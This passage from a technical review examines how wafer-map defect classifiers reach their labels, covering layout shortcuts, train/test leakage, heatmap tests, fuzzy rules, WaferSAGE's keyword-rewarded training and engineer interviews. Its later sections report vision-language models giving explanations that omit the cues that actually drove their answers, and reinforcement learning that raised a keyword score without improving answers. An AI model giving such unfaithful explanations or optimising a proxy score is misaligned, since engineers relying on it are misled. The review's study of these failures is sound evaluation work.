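The gains between versions also don't show how much each kind of information contributes to the final score, because all four versions include the layout and no network was given the failures without it. For Center, the F1 rises from 0.723 with the layout alone to 0.917 with the failures in each band added. A network given only the failures in each band might also reach 0.917, in which case the layout would add nothing to what the failures provide. Tolani acknowledges that the kinds of information may overlap.

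Tolani also suggests that the link may exist because products with certain layouts are prone to certain defects. If so, the layout is useful evidence on those products. But an engineer reads "Edge-Ring" as a description of the wafer being examined, so a label based on the product's history could misdirect the investigation when a wafer doesn't have the product's usual defect. A new layout also has no established link to any defect. Tolani deliberately let the same layouts appear in training and test data to measure their effect, so none of the four scores shows how well a network classifies wafers from a new product.

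How a developer prepares the maps affects how easily a network can use the layout. Tolani padded nearly all of them to 160×160 pixels without enlarging them, which keeps the original grid size visible. Resizing every map to 64×64, as Jia and colleagues did, hides the size only partly. A die on a grid with 27 rows becomes two or three pixels tall, while a die on a grid with 54 rows becomes one or two, and a network could learn the difference. In *Learning Wafer Map Defects with a Channel-Attentive DenseNet and Dual Pooling*, Vishvajith, Gokularaman and colleagues (2026) give their network a separate mask of the valid dies so that it can ignore the empty area around them. This is sensible, but the mask also gives the network the layout in a form that is very easy to use.

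### Cues without a location

The total number of failures has no single location on the map, so a faithful heatmap of a classifier that only counts failures can look like the heatmap of one that recognises shapes. The wafer's outline has a location, but it runs around every map of the same product and can look like a harmless edge effect. A deletion test with zero fill can't remove the background.

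*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes experiments in which networks learned to associate a label with a tag or a stripe on the image. Even though these marks were visible, the heatmaps did not reliably reveal the association to someone who didn't know what to look for. When the mark was missing from the image, the explainers were more likely to raise a false alarm than to reveal a network that relied on it.

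*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more favourable result. A program trained on heatmaps could tell with very high certainty whether a network depended on a misleading cue, even from unrelated images that didn't contain it. The heatmaps evidently contain traces of a shortcut, though none were obvious to a person. But detecting them required prior knowledge of what such traces look like, which a factory checking for an unknown shortcut won't have.

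Combining many heatmaps might help show whether the classifier relies on the layout. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) proposes adding up heatmap scores within meaningful regions of each image and comparing the totals across a collection. On wafer maps, the regions could be the background, the passing dies on the rim, the passing dies inside it and the failed dies. A high background total for Edge-Ring across hundreds of maps would be more suspicious than one bright corner in a single heatmap. This method would still not detect counting, and it requires an explainer that can score the background.

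### Testing a finished classifier

A more direct approach is to change one cue at a time and rerun the classifier. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this with photographs in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressing shape, texture or colour. Earlier work had given networks images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of one object and the texture of another, and counted how often the classification matched each cue. Under suppression, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, contrary to the common view that they favour texture. Reliance on each cue also varied by field, with colour mattering more in medical images and texture in satellite and aerial ones.

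A tester could use the shuffles from Tolani's experiment for the same purpose on wafer maps by applying them to a network already trained on full maps, without retraining it.

| Change to a test map | What stays the same | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the failures across the wafer | Layout, number of failures | An Edge-Loc or Scratch label survives |
| Shuffle the failures within bands | Layout, number of failures in each band | A Scratch label survives |
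| Redraw the failures on another product's layout | Shape and position of the pattern | The label changes |
| Add a few stray failures away from the pattern | Layout, the pattern itself | The label changes |

If a label survives the first shuffle, the tester can change all the failures to passes to distinguish between the remaining explanations. If confidence stays high, it must come from the layout, while a drop suggests that it came from the number of failures. The tester also has to consider which labels should survive, such as Near-full under both shuffles and a complete Edge-Ring under the shuffle within bands.

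A label that disappears after shuffling is weaker evidence, because the classifier may have reacted only to the speckled look of the shuffled map. Redrawing the pattern on another layout avoids this problem, since the new map looks like an ordinary wafer. But if the new layout has a different number of dies, the tester can't keep both the number and the share of failures constant. The six rim failures on the 61-die map from the start of this report are about 10% of its dies. On a 518-die wafer, six failures are only 1%, and the same share would be about 51 failures. The tester should try both versions, in case the classifier responds to only one of them.

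Real maps from other products are even better, where they exist. *Discovering Interesting Plots in Production Yield Data Analytics* (2018) describes a program that learned to recognise edge patterns on one product line and then scanned two others, with about 4,500 and 440 dies per wafer. It picked out 1 of 2,011 wafers on the first and 24 of 7,052 on the second, and all 25 showed a clear edge pattern. This is encouraging evidence that recognition can carry over to a new layout, but the number of edge patterns the program missed is unknown because the result covers only the wafers it selected.

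### Lots and duplicates on both sides of the split

Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the test data that the classifier wouldn't have in use. Wafers from one lot often show the same fault, so a random split can put similar wafers in both the training and test sets. Recognising a familiar lot then raises the network's test score, which may have happened when Khatun and colleagues split their data by wafer. Jia and colleagues and Vishvajith and colleagues both keep all the wafers from a lot in the same set for this reason.

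WM-811K comes with a split into training and test maps, and Tolani confirmed that no lot appears in both sets. However, 92 identical maps appear in both. Some duplicates can occur without copying. On 14 of the Near-full maps, every die failed, and any two such wafers with the same layout have identical maps. Dozens of failures are much less likely to match die for die by chance, so other duplicates may be copies of a single record.

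The effect on overall accuracy is probably small, since 92 is only 0.4% of the number of defect maps. But a few copied maps could noticeably raise the F1 for a rare class such as Near-full.

Tolani removed both kinds of leakage by forming what the paper calls strict groups. All wafers from one lot belong to the same group, and if two lots share an identical map, their groups merge. If lot A shares a map with lot B, and lot B shares a different map with lot C, all three lots stay together even though A and C have no map in common. The 7,952 resulting groups average about three defect maps each. Dividing them into three test sets instead of five left more Near-full maps in each test set.

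Strict groups can still put two lots of the same product on opposite sides of the train/test split, even when both lots were processed on the same faulty machine weeks apart. The Layout-only score of 0.383 comes from data with no shared lots or duplicates, so splitting by lot doesn't remove the layout cue. To rule that cue out of the test score, a developer also has to keep all wafers with the same layout on one side of the split.

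### Identical maps with different labels

Among the duplicates, Tolani found three pairs of identical maps with different labels and removed all six maps. A classifier gives the same answer to the same input, so it would get at least one map in each pair wrong. Three unavoidable errors among 25,519 maps hardly affect the accuracy, but the pairs show that some of the labeling was inconsistent.

Conflicting labels on duplicate maps aren't enough to estimate how common wrong labels are. Three of at least 92 sets of duplicates have conflicting labels, a rate of about 3% at most, but duplicates are not a representative sample. If some are copies of one record, the label was probably copied too, so their agreement is not evidence that it is correct. Maps on which every die failed are also easy to label, so duplicates of them would probably have fewer wrong labels than other maps.

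Other work suggests the trouble extends well beyond three pairs. *WaferSAGE* (2026) reports significant label noise in wafer-map collections. Grouping the maps within each class by visual similarity revealed distinct clusters, which could be finer subtypes or mislabelled maps. Cao and Tao show a WM-811K map labelled Loc whose main group of failures is long and narrow, closer to a Scratch. Their general-purpose model, which followed written rules about shape, recognised 98.7% of the Donut maps in MixedWM38 but only 73.1% of those in WM-811K.

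Unclear labels may encourage shortcuts. If the shape of the failures doesn't show whether a map is Loc or Scratch, a network can reduce its training errors by using anything else that predicts the expert's choice, including the layout. This would also improve its test score if the test labels followed the same pattern. A network that judged only by shape would score lower on those maps, although an engineer might prefer it.

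### A shortcut in inspection photographs

Researchers often call a model that is right for the wrong reason a Clever Hans, after a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions. Hans was actually reading the questioner's facial expressions, and he failed when he could not see their face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

Similar behaviour occurs in industrial inspection. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared explanations with outlined defects and found that every detector it tested was sometimes right for the wrong reason. *Visualizing Neural Network Decisions for Industrial Sound Analysis* (Grollmisch, Johnson and Liebetrau, 2020) reports that visualising what a network has learned can reveal unwanted biases while a factory is still validating a system that detects faulty products by sound.

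The most detailed case comes from *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). They studied a simple detector on the MVTec AD product photographs. The detector learns only from photographs of good items and scores each new photograph by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the most similar good one. They kept the five product types on which it worked best, including bottles, pills and wood. Its average F1 on those five was 0.92.

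Ordinary pixel heatmaps mostly marked the real defects, with some importance scattered over the background. Someone who saw only these heatmaps might well have approved the detector. Kauffmann and colleagues then divided the detector's score by spatial frequency, which separates broad shapes from fine detail. The background contributions came mainly from very fine detail unrelated to the defects.

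This led them to suspect that the detector would fail if the fine detail changed. To test this, they shrank the photographs with a better method that smooths the transitions between pixels. The detector's average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defective items it missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the input slightly, so that neither detector could use the finest detail, almost eliminated the drop. With blurring, the simple detector scored 0.94 before the change of method and 0.93 after it, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96.

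The factory deployment was simulated, and neither detector is a wafer-map classifier. But the explanation led to a specific prediction, a test that confirmed it and a repair that worked. It succeeded because Kauffmann and colleagues went beyond pixels when they described the evidence. The equivalent for wafer maps would be to describe the evidence by layout, number of failures and distance from the centre.

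Changing the resizing method could also harm a wafer-map classifier. Smoothing blends neighbouring values, so a failed die (2) next to the background (0) would gain a thin border of pixels that look like passing dies (1). Running the same maps through the old and new software would show whether the labels change.

Kauffmann and colleagues also describe a shortcut that was visible in the test scores. A classifier of chest X-rays for COVID-19 had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. All the positive scans came from one source, and most of the negative scans came from another. The classifier was right on every scan from the second source but labeled 40% of the negative scans from the first as positive. An explanation of the underlying network showed that it was matching text printed on the images. A developer of wafer-map classifiers could make the same comparison by layout,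 looking for false Edge-Ring labels on products where real edge rings are common.

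## Can the classifier's real reasons be built in or written out?

A classifier built from readable rules needs no heatmap, because the rules produce the label. Their accuracy on wafer maps is harder to judge, since the strongest result depends on labels that experts revised. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can instead name the pattern and give reasons in sentences. Those reasons may describe the wafer map correctly without having influenced the label. On other kinds of images, researchers have found that such models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers.

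### A rule that an engineer can calculate

Park and Kim (2026), in *Fuzzy Inference System for Interpretable Classification of Wafer Map Defect Patterns*, sorted WM-811K maps with a fuzzy inference system, a set of if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. The inputs are measurements of the map, such as Center Zone Density. IEEE's *Fuzzy systems* divides the calculation into three stages. The system first scores, from 0 to 1, how well a word like "high" describes each measurement. It then works out how strongly each rule applies, and finally combines the results into one output.

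Here are two invented rules of this type, where density means the share of dies in a zone that failed:

- IF centre density is high AND rim density is low THEN Center
- IF centre density is low AND middle-ring density is high THEN Donut

A common way to calculate the degrees is a bell curve, as in *Explainable machine learning workflows for radio astronomical data processing* (2026):

degree = exp(−(x − m)² / 2s²)

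Here x is the measurement, m is the value that fits the word perfectly, and s sets how quickly the fit falls off. Suppose m is 1 for "high" and 0 for "low", and s is 0.4 for both. On one wafer, 60% of the central dies failed, 30% of those in the middle ring and 10% of those on the rim. Multiplying the two degrees gives the strength of each rule:

| Rule | First condition | Second condition | Strength |
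|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Donut | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

If the system picks the strongest rule, the label is Center. An engineer can also use the classifier's own arithmetic to work out exactly what would have changed the label. With the other two densities fixed, the label would have been Donut if fewer than 26% of the central dies had failed.

Close to 26%, the two rule strengths are almost equal, so the engineer can see that the map is a borderline case. WM-811K contains many such maps, and Chu and Chung argue that the diagnostic action should depend on how ambiguous the map is. The two rule strengths provide a simple measure of that ambiguity.

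Jia and colleagues call Park and Kim's system "intrinsically interpretable". The description fits the rules, but an engineer also needs to understand the measurements. Density ignores arrangement, so the two rules above can't distinguish a solid cluster from the same number of failures scattered across the same zone. Classification of Scratch worsened the most when Tolani shuffled the failures within bands. A rule for Scratch therefore needs some measurement of shape, which is harder than density to reduce to a number that an engineer can check at a glance.

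Readable rules make shortcuts easier to spot, because anyone can check whether the layout is among the measurements the rules use.

### The accuracy of readable rules

Park and Kim compared four classifiers of single patterns:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 99.20% |
| Neural network using measurements | 91.63% |
| Fuzzy rules combined with a neural network | 88.55% |
| Convolutional network | 81.06% |

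On these figures, readability doesn't reduce performance, and the readable rules lead the convolutional network by 18 points. But Park and Kim had experts review and refine the labels beforehand to deal with label noise. If an expert relabels maps by criteria close to the rules, the rules will match the new labels almost automatically. The convolutional network also looks weak. Tolani's ordinary network classified 89.5% of maps correctly across the same collection's eight patterns, with almost all the original labels and with every lot kept on one side of the split. The two tests differ too much for a direct ranking, but a stronger network might have closed much of the gap.

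A fairer contest would use new maps, labelled by experts who had seen neither the rules nor the measurements.

### Eight measurements beside the image

Measurements can also go into a neural network along with the image. In another experiment from 2026, researchers gave a small convolutional network eight of them:

- the average distance of the failures from the centre, and the spread of those distances
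- the share of dies that failed
- the share of failures in each of three circular bands
- how elongated the group of failures is
- how widely the failures spread around the wafer by angle

For the invented map from the start of this report, the average distance is 0.87 of the wafer's radius, 11% of the dies failed, and 86% of the failures are in the outer band. These numbers correctly suggest an edge pattern.

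The last measurement is less helpful here. It divides the wafer into 36 sectors of 10° and calculates the entropy of the failures, which is highest when they are spread evenly over many sectors. Each of the map's seven failures is in its own sector. If the six rim failures were spread around the whole rim, each would still be in its own sector, so the entropy wouldn't change even though the arc that made the map Edge-Loc would be gone. The measurement works better with dozens of failures, because many of those in an arc then fall in the same few sectors.

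Adding all eight measurements raised accuracy on the eight defect patterns from 60.0% to 72.7%, with both networks using the same data split. Edge-Loc gained most, its F1 rising from 0.384 to 0.672, while Scratch rose only from 0.276 to 0.378. Most of the measurements made the network worse when added alone. Each result comes from a single training run, and validation accuracy swung by up to 10 points from one pass through the data to the next, so the small differences mean little.

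The 12.7-point gain started from a low base. Tolani's 89.5% comes from a harder split, since the smaller network's data were divided at random by wafer. Even Tolani's network for maps shuffled within bands was right 79% of the time. One likely reason for the low base is that the small network reduces the image to 128 numbers, apparently one per filter, and so loses most of the information about where the failures are. Tolani avoided this step to keep a centre cluster distinguishable from a rim one. The distances and bands may only have restored the location information that the small network had lost.

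Adding readable inputs doesn't make a network readable either. The eight numbers pass through two layers of their own and then mix with the image features, so no one can tell from the label which of them mattered. A tester could find out by changing one number and keeping the image the same, but the network would then receive a combination that no real wafer produces.

It may be better to weigh accuracy against readability separately for each pattern. *A stacking ensemble classifier with handcrafted and convolutional features* reports that handcrafted features and convolutional networks are strong on different patterns. Near-full is an obvious candidate for a readable rule because the number of failures is almost enough to identify it, while Scratch is a poor candidate.

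### COFA and attention trained on counterfactuals

*COFA* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to make a network's attention, the weights that make it emphasise some parts of the map, reflect cause and effect. In the first step, Explain, an explainer looks for pixels whose adjustment could change the classifier's prediction. A map altered in this way is called a counterfactual example. In the second step, Reinforce, the classifier uses those pixels as attention while it learns to classify more reliably.

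The reported accuracy is 98.1% on WM-811K and 92.5% on MixedWM38, more than five points above other attention designs. This is evidence that the guidance helps classification, but it doesn't establish that the attention is faithful, and there are reasons to doubt that the training guarantees this.

The counterfactual pixels describe the classifier as it was when the explainer was run. Reinforcement then changes the classifier, which may end up relying on other pixels. Reinforcement could also make a shortcut worse. Suppose the first classifier recognises Edge-Ring partly from the layout. The explainer may then correctly pick out background pixels at the corners of the grid, because changing them changes the prediction. Using those pixels as attention would train the second classifier to rely more on the corners.

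*Learn-Explain-Reinforce* (2021) applied a similar idea to brain scans. It alters a scan to look as normal as possible and, separately, as Alzheimer's-like as possible, then combines the two sets of changes into a map that guides attention. The method assumes that those changes mark the regions affected by the disease. COFA needs a similar assumption about defects, which is risky on WM-811K because of the layout cue.

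An auditor could run the same deletion tests on the finished classifier's attention as on any heatmap, comparing deletion in order of attention with deletion in random order. If the attention passed, the reason to trust it as an explanation would be that result, not the way the network was trained.

### Rules in a prompt

The rules that Cao and Tao gave to GPT-4o are as readable as Park and Kim's. Each rule gives the pattern's shape, its location and what would exclude it. Center, for example, is a dense, mostly solid cluster near the middle, and a hollow shape rules it out. Cao and Tao list the rules in the prompt in the order Donut, Scratch, Edge, Random, Center, Local, and tell the model to consider earlier rules first if several seem to fit. A program also colours the five largest connected groups of failed dies before the map goes to the model.

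The experiments on MixedWM38 show how much each part contributes:

| Prompt | All six patterns | Center | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rules, no colouring | 37.5% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| Names of the patterns only | 63.6% | 69.7% | 90.9% |
| Full rules, five groups coloured | 93.8% | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| The same, with Center and Local swapped | 91.1% | 94.3% | 86.8% |

The rule that matches a label is not necessarily the reason the model chose that label, because the model may not manage to follow the rules in its prompt. The table shows that without colouring, the model recognised fewer than one in ten Center maps, even though the prompt included the full rule for Center.

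The last row is more revealing because it swaps only Center and Local, the final two rules, and leaves the earlier ones, including Edge and Random, in place. If the model applied the rules in order, it would label a map that fit the Edge rule before reaching Center or Local. Yet accuracy on Edge fell by 10 points, or about 200 of 2,000 maps. Cao and Tao ran each map only once, but random variation is unlikely to explain a drop that large. They describe the order as a bias on a model that processes the whole prompt jointly, rather than as a decision tree.

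The model returned only a label, so the experiment produced no written reasons to test. It also used a GPT-4o version from August 2024, and current models may follow such a list more closely.

### WaferSAGE and its rubrics

*WaferSAGE* comes from a chip manufacturer, Shanghai Huahong Grace, and a Shanghai university. It trains a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to answer questions about a wafer map in words, including where the failures are, what they look like and which process step may have caused them. The model can run inside the factory, which matters because chip makers don't allow wafer data to leave the site.

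Since no collection of such questions and answers existed, other models generated the training data. Gemini 3 Flash described each map, and DeepSeek-V3.2 turned the description into a rubric listing keywords that a good answer must contain and others that it must avoid. The pipeline used the description and rubric to generate 8 to 10 questions and answers per map, about 29,000 examples in all. The model was then trained on these examples, followed by reinforcement learning that gave higher rewards to answers that scored well on the rubrics.

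The keyword score for one topic starts from two parts:

hit score = min(1, 1.5 × share of required keywords present)

avoid score = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × number of forbidden keywords present)

The team then chose weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two parts, because the resulting scores agreed best with the 1-to-10 scores that another model, GPT-5-mini, gave to the same kind of answers. Suppose the rubric for an Edge-Loc map requires "edge", "right" and "arc" and forbids "centre". An answer that contains two of the three required words gets a full hit score. If it also places failures in the centre, it still scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975.

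| Model | GPT-5-mini's score | Keyword score |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 3.78 | 0.292 |
| After training on the examples | 6.48 | 0.403 |
| After reinforcement learning | 6.49 | 0.449 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.15 | 0.422 |

Training on the examples helped a lot. Reinforcement learning rewarded the keyword score and raised it, but left the other score almost unchanged. The correlation between the two scores is only 0.29, so a higher keyword score is weak evidence of a better answer. The test set was also small, and the paper gives its size as 31 maps in one place and 54 in another.

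Gemini's first place needs some caution too, because Gemini drafted the rubrics for the test maps, although people then checked those rubrics. This matters most for the causes of defects. A rubric written from the map alone, without the wafer's process history, can only contain plausible causes, and published lists of causes disagree, so a model earns full marks by repeating Gemini's guess.

### A correct description can be a false reason

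A rubric compares the answer only with the wafer map, so it can't test faithfulness, which depends on the process that produced the label. A localisation score can't test it either, for much the same reason. For example, a model might label a map Edge-Ring because the layout belongs to a product with many edge rings, then generate an explanation that the failures form a continuous band along the whole rim. If the map does show a ring, the explanation contains every keyword and gets a perfect score. The same model may fail on the next product without any earlier sign of trouble in its answers.

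Rewards do not always fix this problem. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied models that mix pieces of the image into their written reasoning. They attribute the unfaithful visual reasoning to training that rewarded its format but not the correctness of the visual information. *WaferSAGE* does reward content, which is better, but it does not reward the model for giving reasons that its label depends on.

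Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, measured how often models' explanations mention something that influenced their answers. They used 50 pictures of coloured polygons, each with a question that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had answered correctly. When they added marks to the image endorsing a wrong option, the model chose that option 44 times, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention the marks. Adding a misleading sentence as well raised the number of wrong answers to 49, but only 6 explanations mentioned neither cue. Most mentioned only the sentence, and 8 of the 49 mentioned the marks.

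Asking the model for the evidence first didn't improve its answers either. On 40 matched pictures, silent errors fell from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the wrong option 39 times.

These results come from planted cues and small models, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. The pattern is still a warning for wafer maps, where the cues most likely to mislead, such as the layout, are visual and nobody points them out in words.

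### Changing the feature that the reason names

A more direct test is to edit whatever the explanation cites and ask the model again. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 pairs of images and questions. In one example, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as the reason. After an image editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited strings.

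A model passes on an edited image only if both its answer and its explanation fit the new image. The answer can stay the same if the object is still recognisable, as a car without headlights is by its tyres, but the explanation must stop citing the headlights. Six models passed between 44% and 60% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest. Another language model marked the responses, and replacing it lowered Gemini's score from 60% to 54%, so the figures are approximate.

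Ding and colleagues had to check every edit, because image editors often alter more than they should. On a wafer map, a program can change exactly the dies it is told to and nothing else. Suppose a model labels the invented map "Edge-Loc" and gives as its reason that the failures follow the right-hand rim:

| Edit | Result if the reason is sound | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Change the six rim failures to passes | Label and reason both disappear | Either one survives |
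| Mirror the map | Same label, but the reason names the left-hand rim | The reason still names the right |
| Rearrange the six failures into a line running inwards | The label becomes Scratch | The label stays Edge-Loc |
| Redraw the arc on another product's layout | Same label and reason | The label changes |

The first three edits change something the reason mentions. The fourth changes something the reason leaves out, so it can reveal an unreported influence. Because a language model's output may vary for the same question, the tester should also repeat the question on the unedited map and count how often the label changes.

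A model can fail an edit test because the task is too hard for it. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) argues that this cannot be told apart from unfaithful reasoning when the questions have a correct answer. A model that misses the mirrored arc may be bad at reading small maps, as GPT-4o seems to have been when the maps were not coloured. Asking the model where the failures lie on the edited map, without mentioning patterns, would help to distinguish the two causes.

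Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Ding and colleagues say that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency. A model would pass all four edits even if it recognised the arc, chose the label, and then described the arc in a sentence that played no part in the choice.

A tester has to change the written reason to find out whether the label depends on it. Liu and colleagues do this by altering a model's visual or written steps and measuring how much its prediction changes. On the invented map, the model would write its reason first, and the tester would replace "follow the rim" with "run inwards from the rim" before the model chose a label. If the label is still "Edge-Loc", the written reason probably wasn't decisive. An engineer might even prefer that result, since it could mean that the model relied on the map rather than on a false statement about it.

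## What do engineers need from an explanation, and does it improve their decisions?

Engineers at the chip maker Infineon said in interviews that they want an AI system to show where a fault is, the confidence of each prediction and what would happen if they changed a setting. A heatmap on a wafer map does little of this, because it highlights dies, not machines. Heatmaps did improve the decisions of workers inspecting electronic products in a factory. In other experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers, and heatmaps did not clearly protect doctors against a biased model.

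### Four interviews at Infineon

In *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić (2026) interviewed four engineers at Infineon for about 15 minutes each. Two were process engineers, who keep production steps running from day to day, and two were development engineers, who work on new process recipes.

The interviews concerned virtual metrology, which predicts a measurement, such as film thickness, from sensor readings from the machine that processed the wafer. If the predictions are good enough, the factory can skip some physical measurements. Naming the pattern on a wafer map is a different task, so the last column of the table is an inference about what each question would mean for that task.

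| Question | Who asked it | Equivalent for a wafer-map classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong, and where should I look? | Process engineers | Which machine caused the pattern? |
| Is the system working correctly now? | Process engineers | Do its labels still match those of experts? |
| Has maintenance, a recipe or the product changed? | Process engineers | Is this layout new to the classifier? |
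| How confident is the prediction, and is there enough data behind it? | Development engineers | How often is this label right, and how many similar maps were in the training data? |
| What happens if I change this parameter? | Development engineers | Which dies would have to change for the label to change? |

The process engineers wanted limits, alerts and scheduled checks, and had little interest in how the algorithm works. The development engineers wanted a basic understanding of the algorithm so they could judge how far to rely on it in unusual cases.

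Participants also expected a new system to run in parallel with existing procedures before anyone relied on it. Mević and Krivić first describe this expectation as common, but later attribute it mainly to the development engineers. Participants agreed more about responsibility, saying that people must answer for a wrong prediction and that management should decide who is responsible before the system goes into use.

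Four interviews are enough to find questions worth asking, but not to show how common those questions are. With two people per role, differences between the roles could just as well come from education or experience, since the four ranged from a high-school graduate to two people with doctorates and had been at the company for 1.5 to 25 years. Mević and Krivić call their findings exploratory.

They also report that nobody asked for scores showing how much each input contributed to a prediction, which is what SHAP provides. I would not read much into that, because people rarely ask for a tool they haven't seen. AI was hardly part of the participants' daily work, and the list of interview questions doesn't include one about their reaction to a SHAP chart or a heatmap.

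### Dies on the map, machines in the factory

In virtual metrology, the inputs are readings such as chamber pressure, so an explainer that marks pressure as important gives the engineer something to inspect. The inputs to a wafer-map classifier are test results, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap can only highlight places on the wafer. For the invented map from the start of this report, it might show the six failures on the right-hand rim, which the engineer can already see. To find the machine responsible, the engineer needs the wafer's process history and the factory's table of causes.

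A what-if test that changes a failed die to a passing one on the wafer map can show what the classifier's label depends on, but it can't show how a different annealing temperature would affect the next lot.

The requests for confidence, alerts and parallel running are easier to apply to wafer maps. A factory could let the classifier label maps for some months while experts label the same maps without seeing its labels. The trial would measure its accuracy on current products, but a classifier that relied on the layout could do well as long as the products stayed the same. One Infineon participant wanted to see correct predictions outside the normal range of parameters. For wafer maps, that would mean including products with new layouts in the trial.

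### Kioxia's attention heads

Kioxia, a Japanese memory chip maker, already uses deep learning to classify microscopic defects at its Yokkaichi plant, where inspection tools take hundreds of thousands of images a day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Kioxia's AI breakthrough puts chip flaws in sharp focus* (2026), an engineer with a borderline label needs to know which part of the image the classifier relied on. In December 2026, Kioxia (2026) announced what it calls a high-precision, interpretable technology for visual AI.

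The underlying research does not yet answer the engineer's question. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) changed how a vision transformer learns and tested the result on everyday photographs. They started from DINOv2, which uses unlabelled images to train a student network to reproduce a teacher network's output. In a network trained this way, the attention heads tend to concentrate on the same central area, even though each has its own attention weights.

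To spread them out, the team added two exercises. Both use a rectangle placed at random in the image:

- The teacher sees only what is inside the rectangle. The student sees the whole image, but only the heads that attend most to the rectangle contribute to its output.
- The teacher sees the image with the rectangle masked. The student again sees everything, but uses the heads that attend most to the area outside.

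In both cases, the student's output has to match the teacher's. To select heads in the last attention layer, the program sets the output of the other heads to zero and scales up the output of the selected ones to compensate. If it keeps 4 of 16 heads, it multiplies their output by 4. Over many images, different heads come to specialise in different areas.

The team measured how well the combined attention of all the heads covered the outlined objects in photographs:

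| Large model | Overlap with outlined objects | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 63.7% | 82.6% |
| With the first exercise | 63.9% | 81.4% |
| With the second exercise | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| With both | 67.3% | 81.8% |

The exercises helped only in combination, and they slightly reduced accuracy. They also lengthened training from about 70 hours to 130, by MoveTheNeedle.news' figures.

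Overlap with an outlined object measures localisation, not faithfulness. A bright spot doesn't prove what determined the answer, a caution also made in the news article. It is also unclear whether wafer maps need the remedy. The heads may gather in the middle because everyday photographs usually have their subject there, whereas the training data for a wafer-map network includes thousands of edge patterns.

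Specialised heads might make one kind of faithfulness test easier. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that users could switch off individual heads to customise a model. A tester could likewise switch off the heads that attend to the right-hand rim and check whether the model's confidence in Edge-Loc falls. The result would need careful interpretation, because the tokens are already mixed by the last layer. Kioxia has given no timetable for trials in its factories.

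### Two labels for an ambiguous map

Chu and Chung address the development engineers' question about confidence more directly, with a system that gives the engineer one label, two candidate labels or a request for full review.

The system first describes the shape of each training map with 23 measurements. Ten give the density of failures in circular bands, six describe how failures are spread around the rim, and seven capture properties such as elongation and hollowness. The system uses these measurements to calculate how closely the maps of each pattern resemble those of every other pattern, and stores the results in a table with one row per pattern. In each row, the pattern itself gets 0.8 and the other seven share the remaining 0.2, with larger shares for those that resemble it more closely. An equal division would give each of the seven 0.029.

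For a new map, the system applies three rules:

1. If the confidence in the top label is at least 0.95, show that label alone.
2. Otherwise, look up the top two labels in the table. If their entry is at least 0.015, show both.
3. Otherwise, ask for full review.

Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.62 for Edge-Loc and 0.30 for Scratch. The first rule doesn't apply, so the outcome depends on how similar the two patterns are in the table. A pair that includes "none" never qualifies, so its map goes to full review.

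On the WM-811K test maps, the system gave 94.2% a single label, and 99.75% of those labels were correct. It gave two labels to 1.9% of the maps. For these, the top label was correct 77.1% of the time, and one of the two labels was correct 95.2% of the time. The other 3.8% of the maps went to full review.

These averages are dominated by "none" maps, which make up 85% of the test set. The picture is quite different for individual patterns, as the counts in the article show:

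| Labelled pattern | Test maps | One label | Two labels | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,486 | 97% | under 1% | 3% |
| Edge-Ring | 1,936 | 95% | 3% | 1% |
| Center | 859 | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| Scratch | 239 | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| Donut | 111 | 59% | 39% | 3% |
| Edge-Loc | 1,038 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Loc | 718 | 54% | 25% | 22% |

An engineer would therefore have to look at more than four in ten Edge-Loc maps. That may be right for maps that are hard to label, but it is much more work than an engineer would expect from the overall figure. The 99.75% may also overstate accuracy on defect maps. It corresponds to about 80 wrong labels, and if most of them were on the roughly 3,900 defect maps that received a single label, the error rate on those maps would be about 2%.

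Chu and Chung compared their rules with a simpler system that shows two labels whenever their combined confidence reaches 0.95. The simpler system showed two labels for 4.8% of maps, but three-quarters of those pairs included "none". Chu and Chung consider these pairs less informative because they don't offer a choice between two defects. Still, it is reasonable to ask an engineer whether a map shows an Edge-Loc defect or none, and answering may take less time than a full review.

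### What a wrong pair would cost

To estimate the benefit, Chu and Chung assigned a cost of 1 to a full review and 10 to a wrong single label. If checking a pair costs 0.2, the average cost per map is 0.0656, which is 19% lower than the 0.0810 for a system without pairs.

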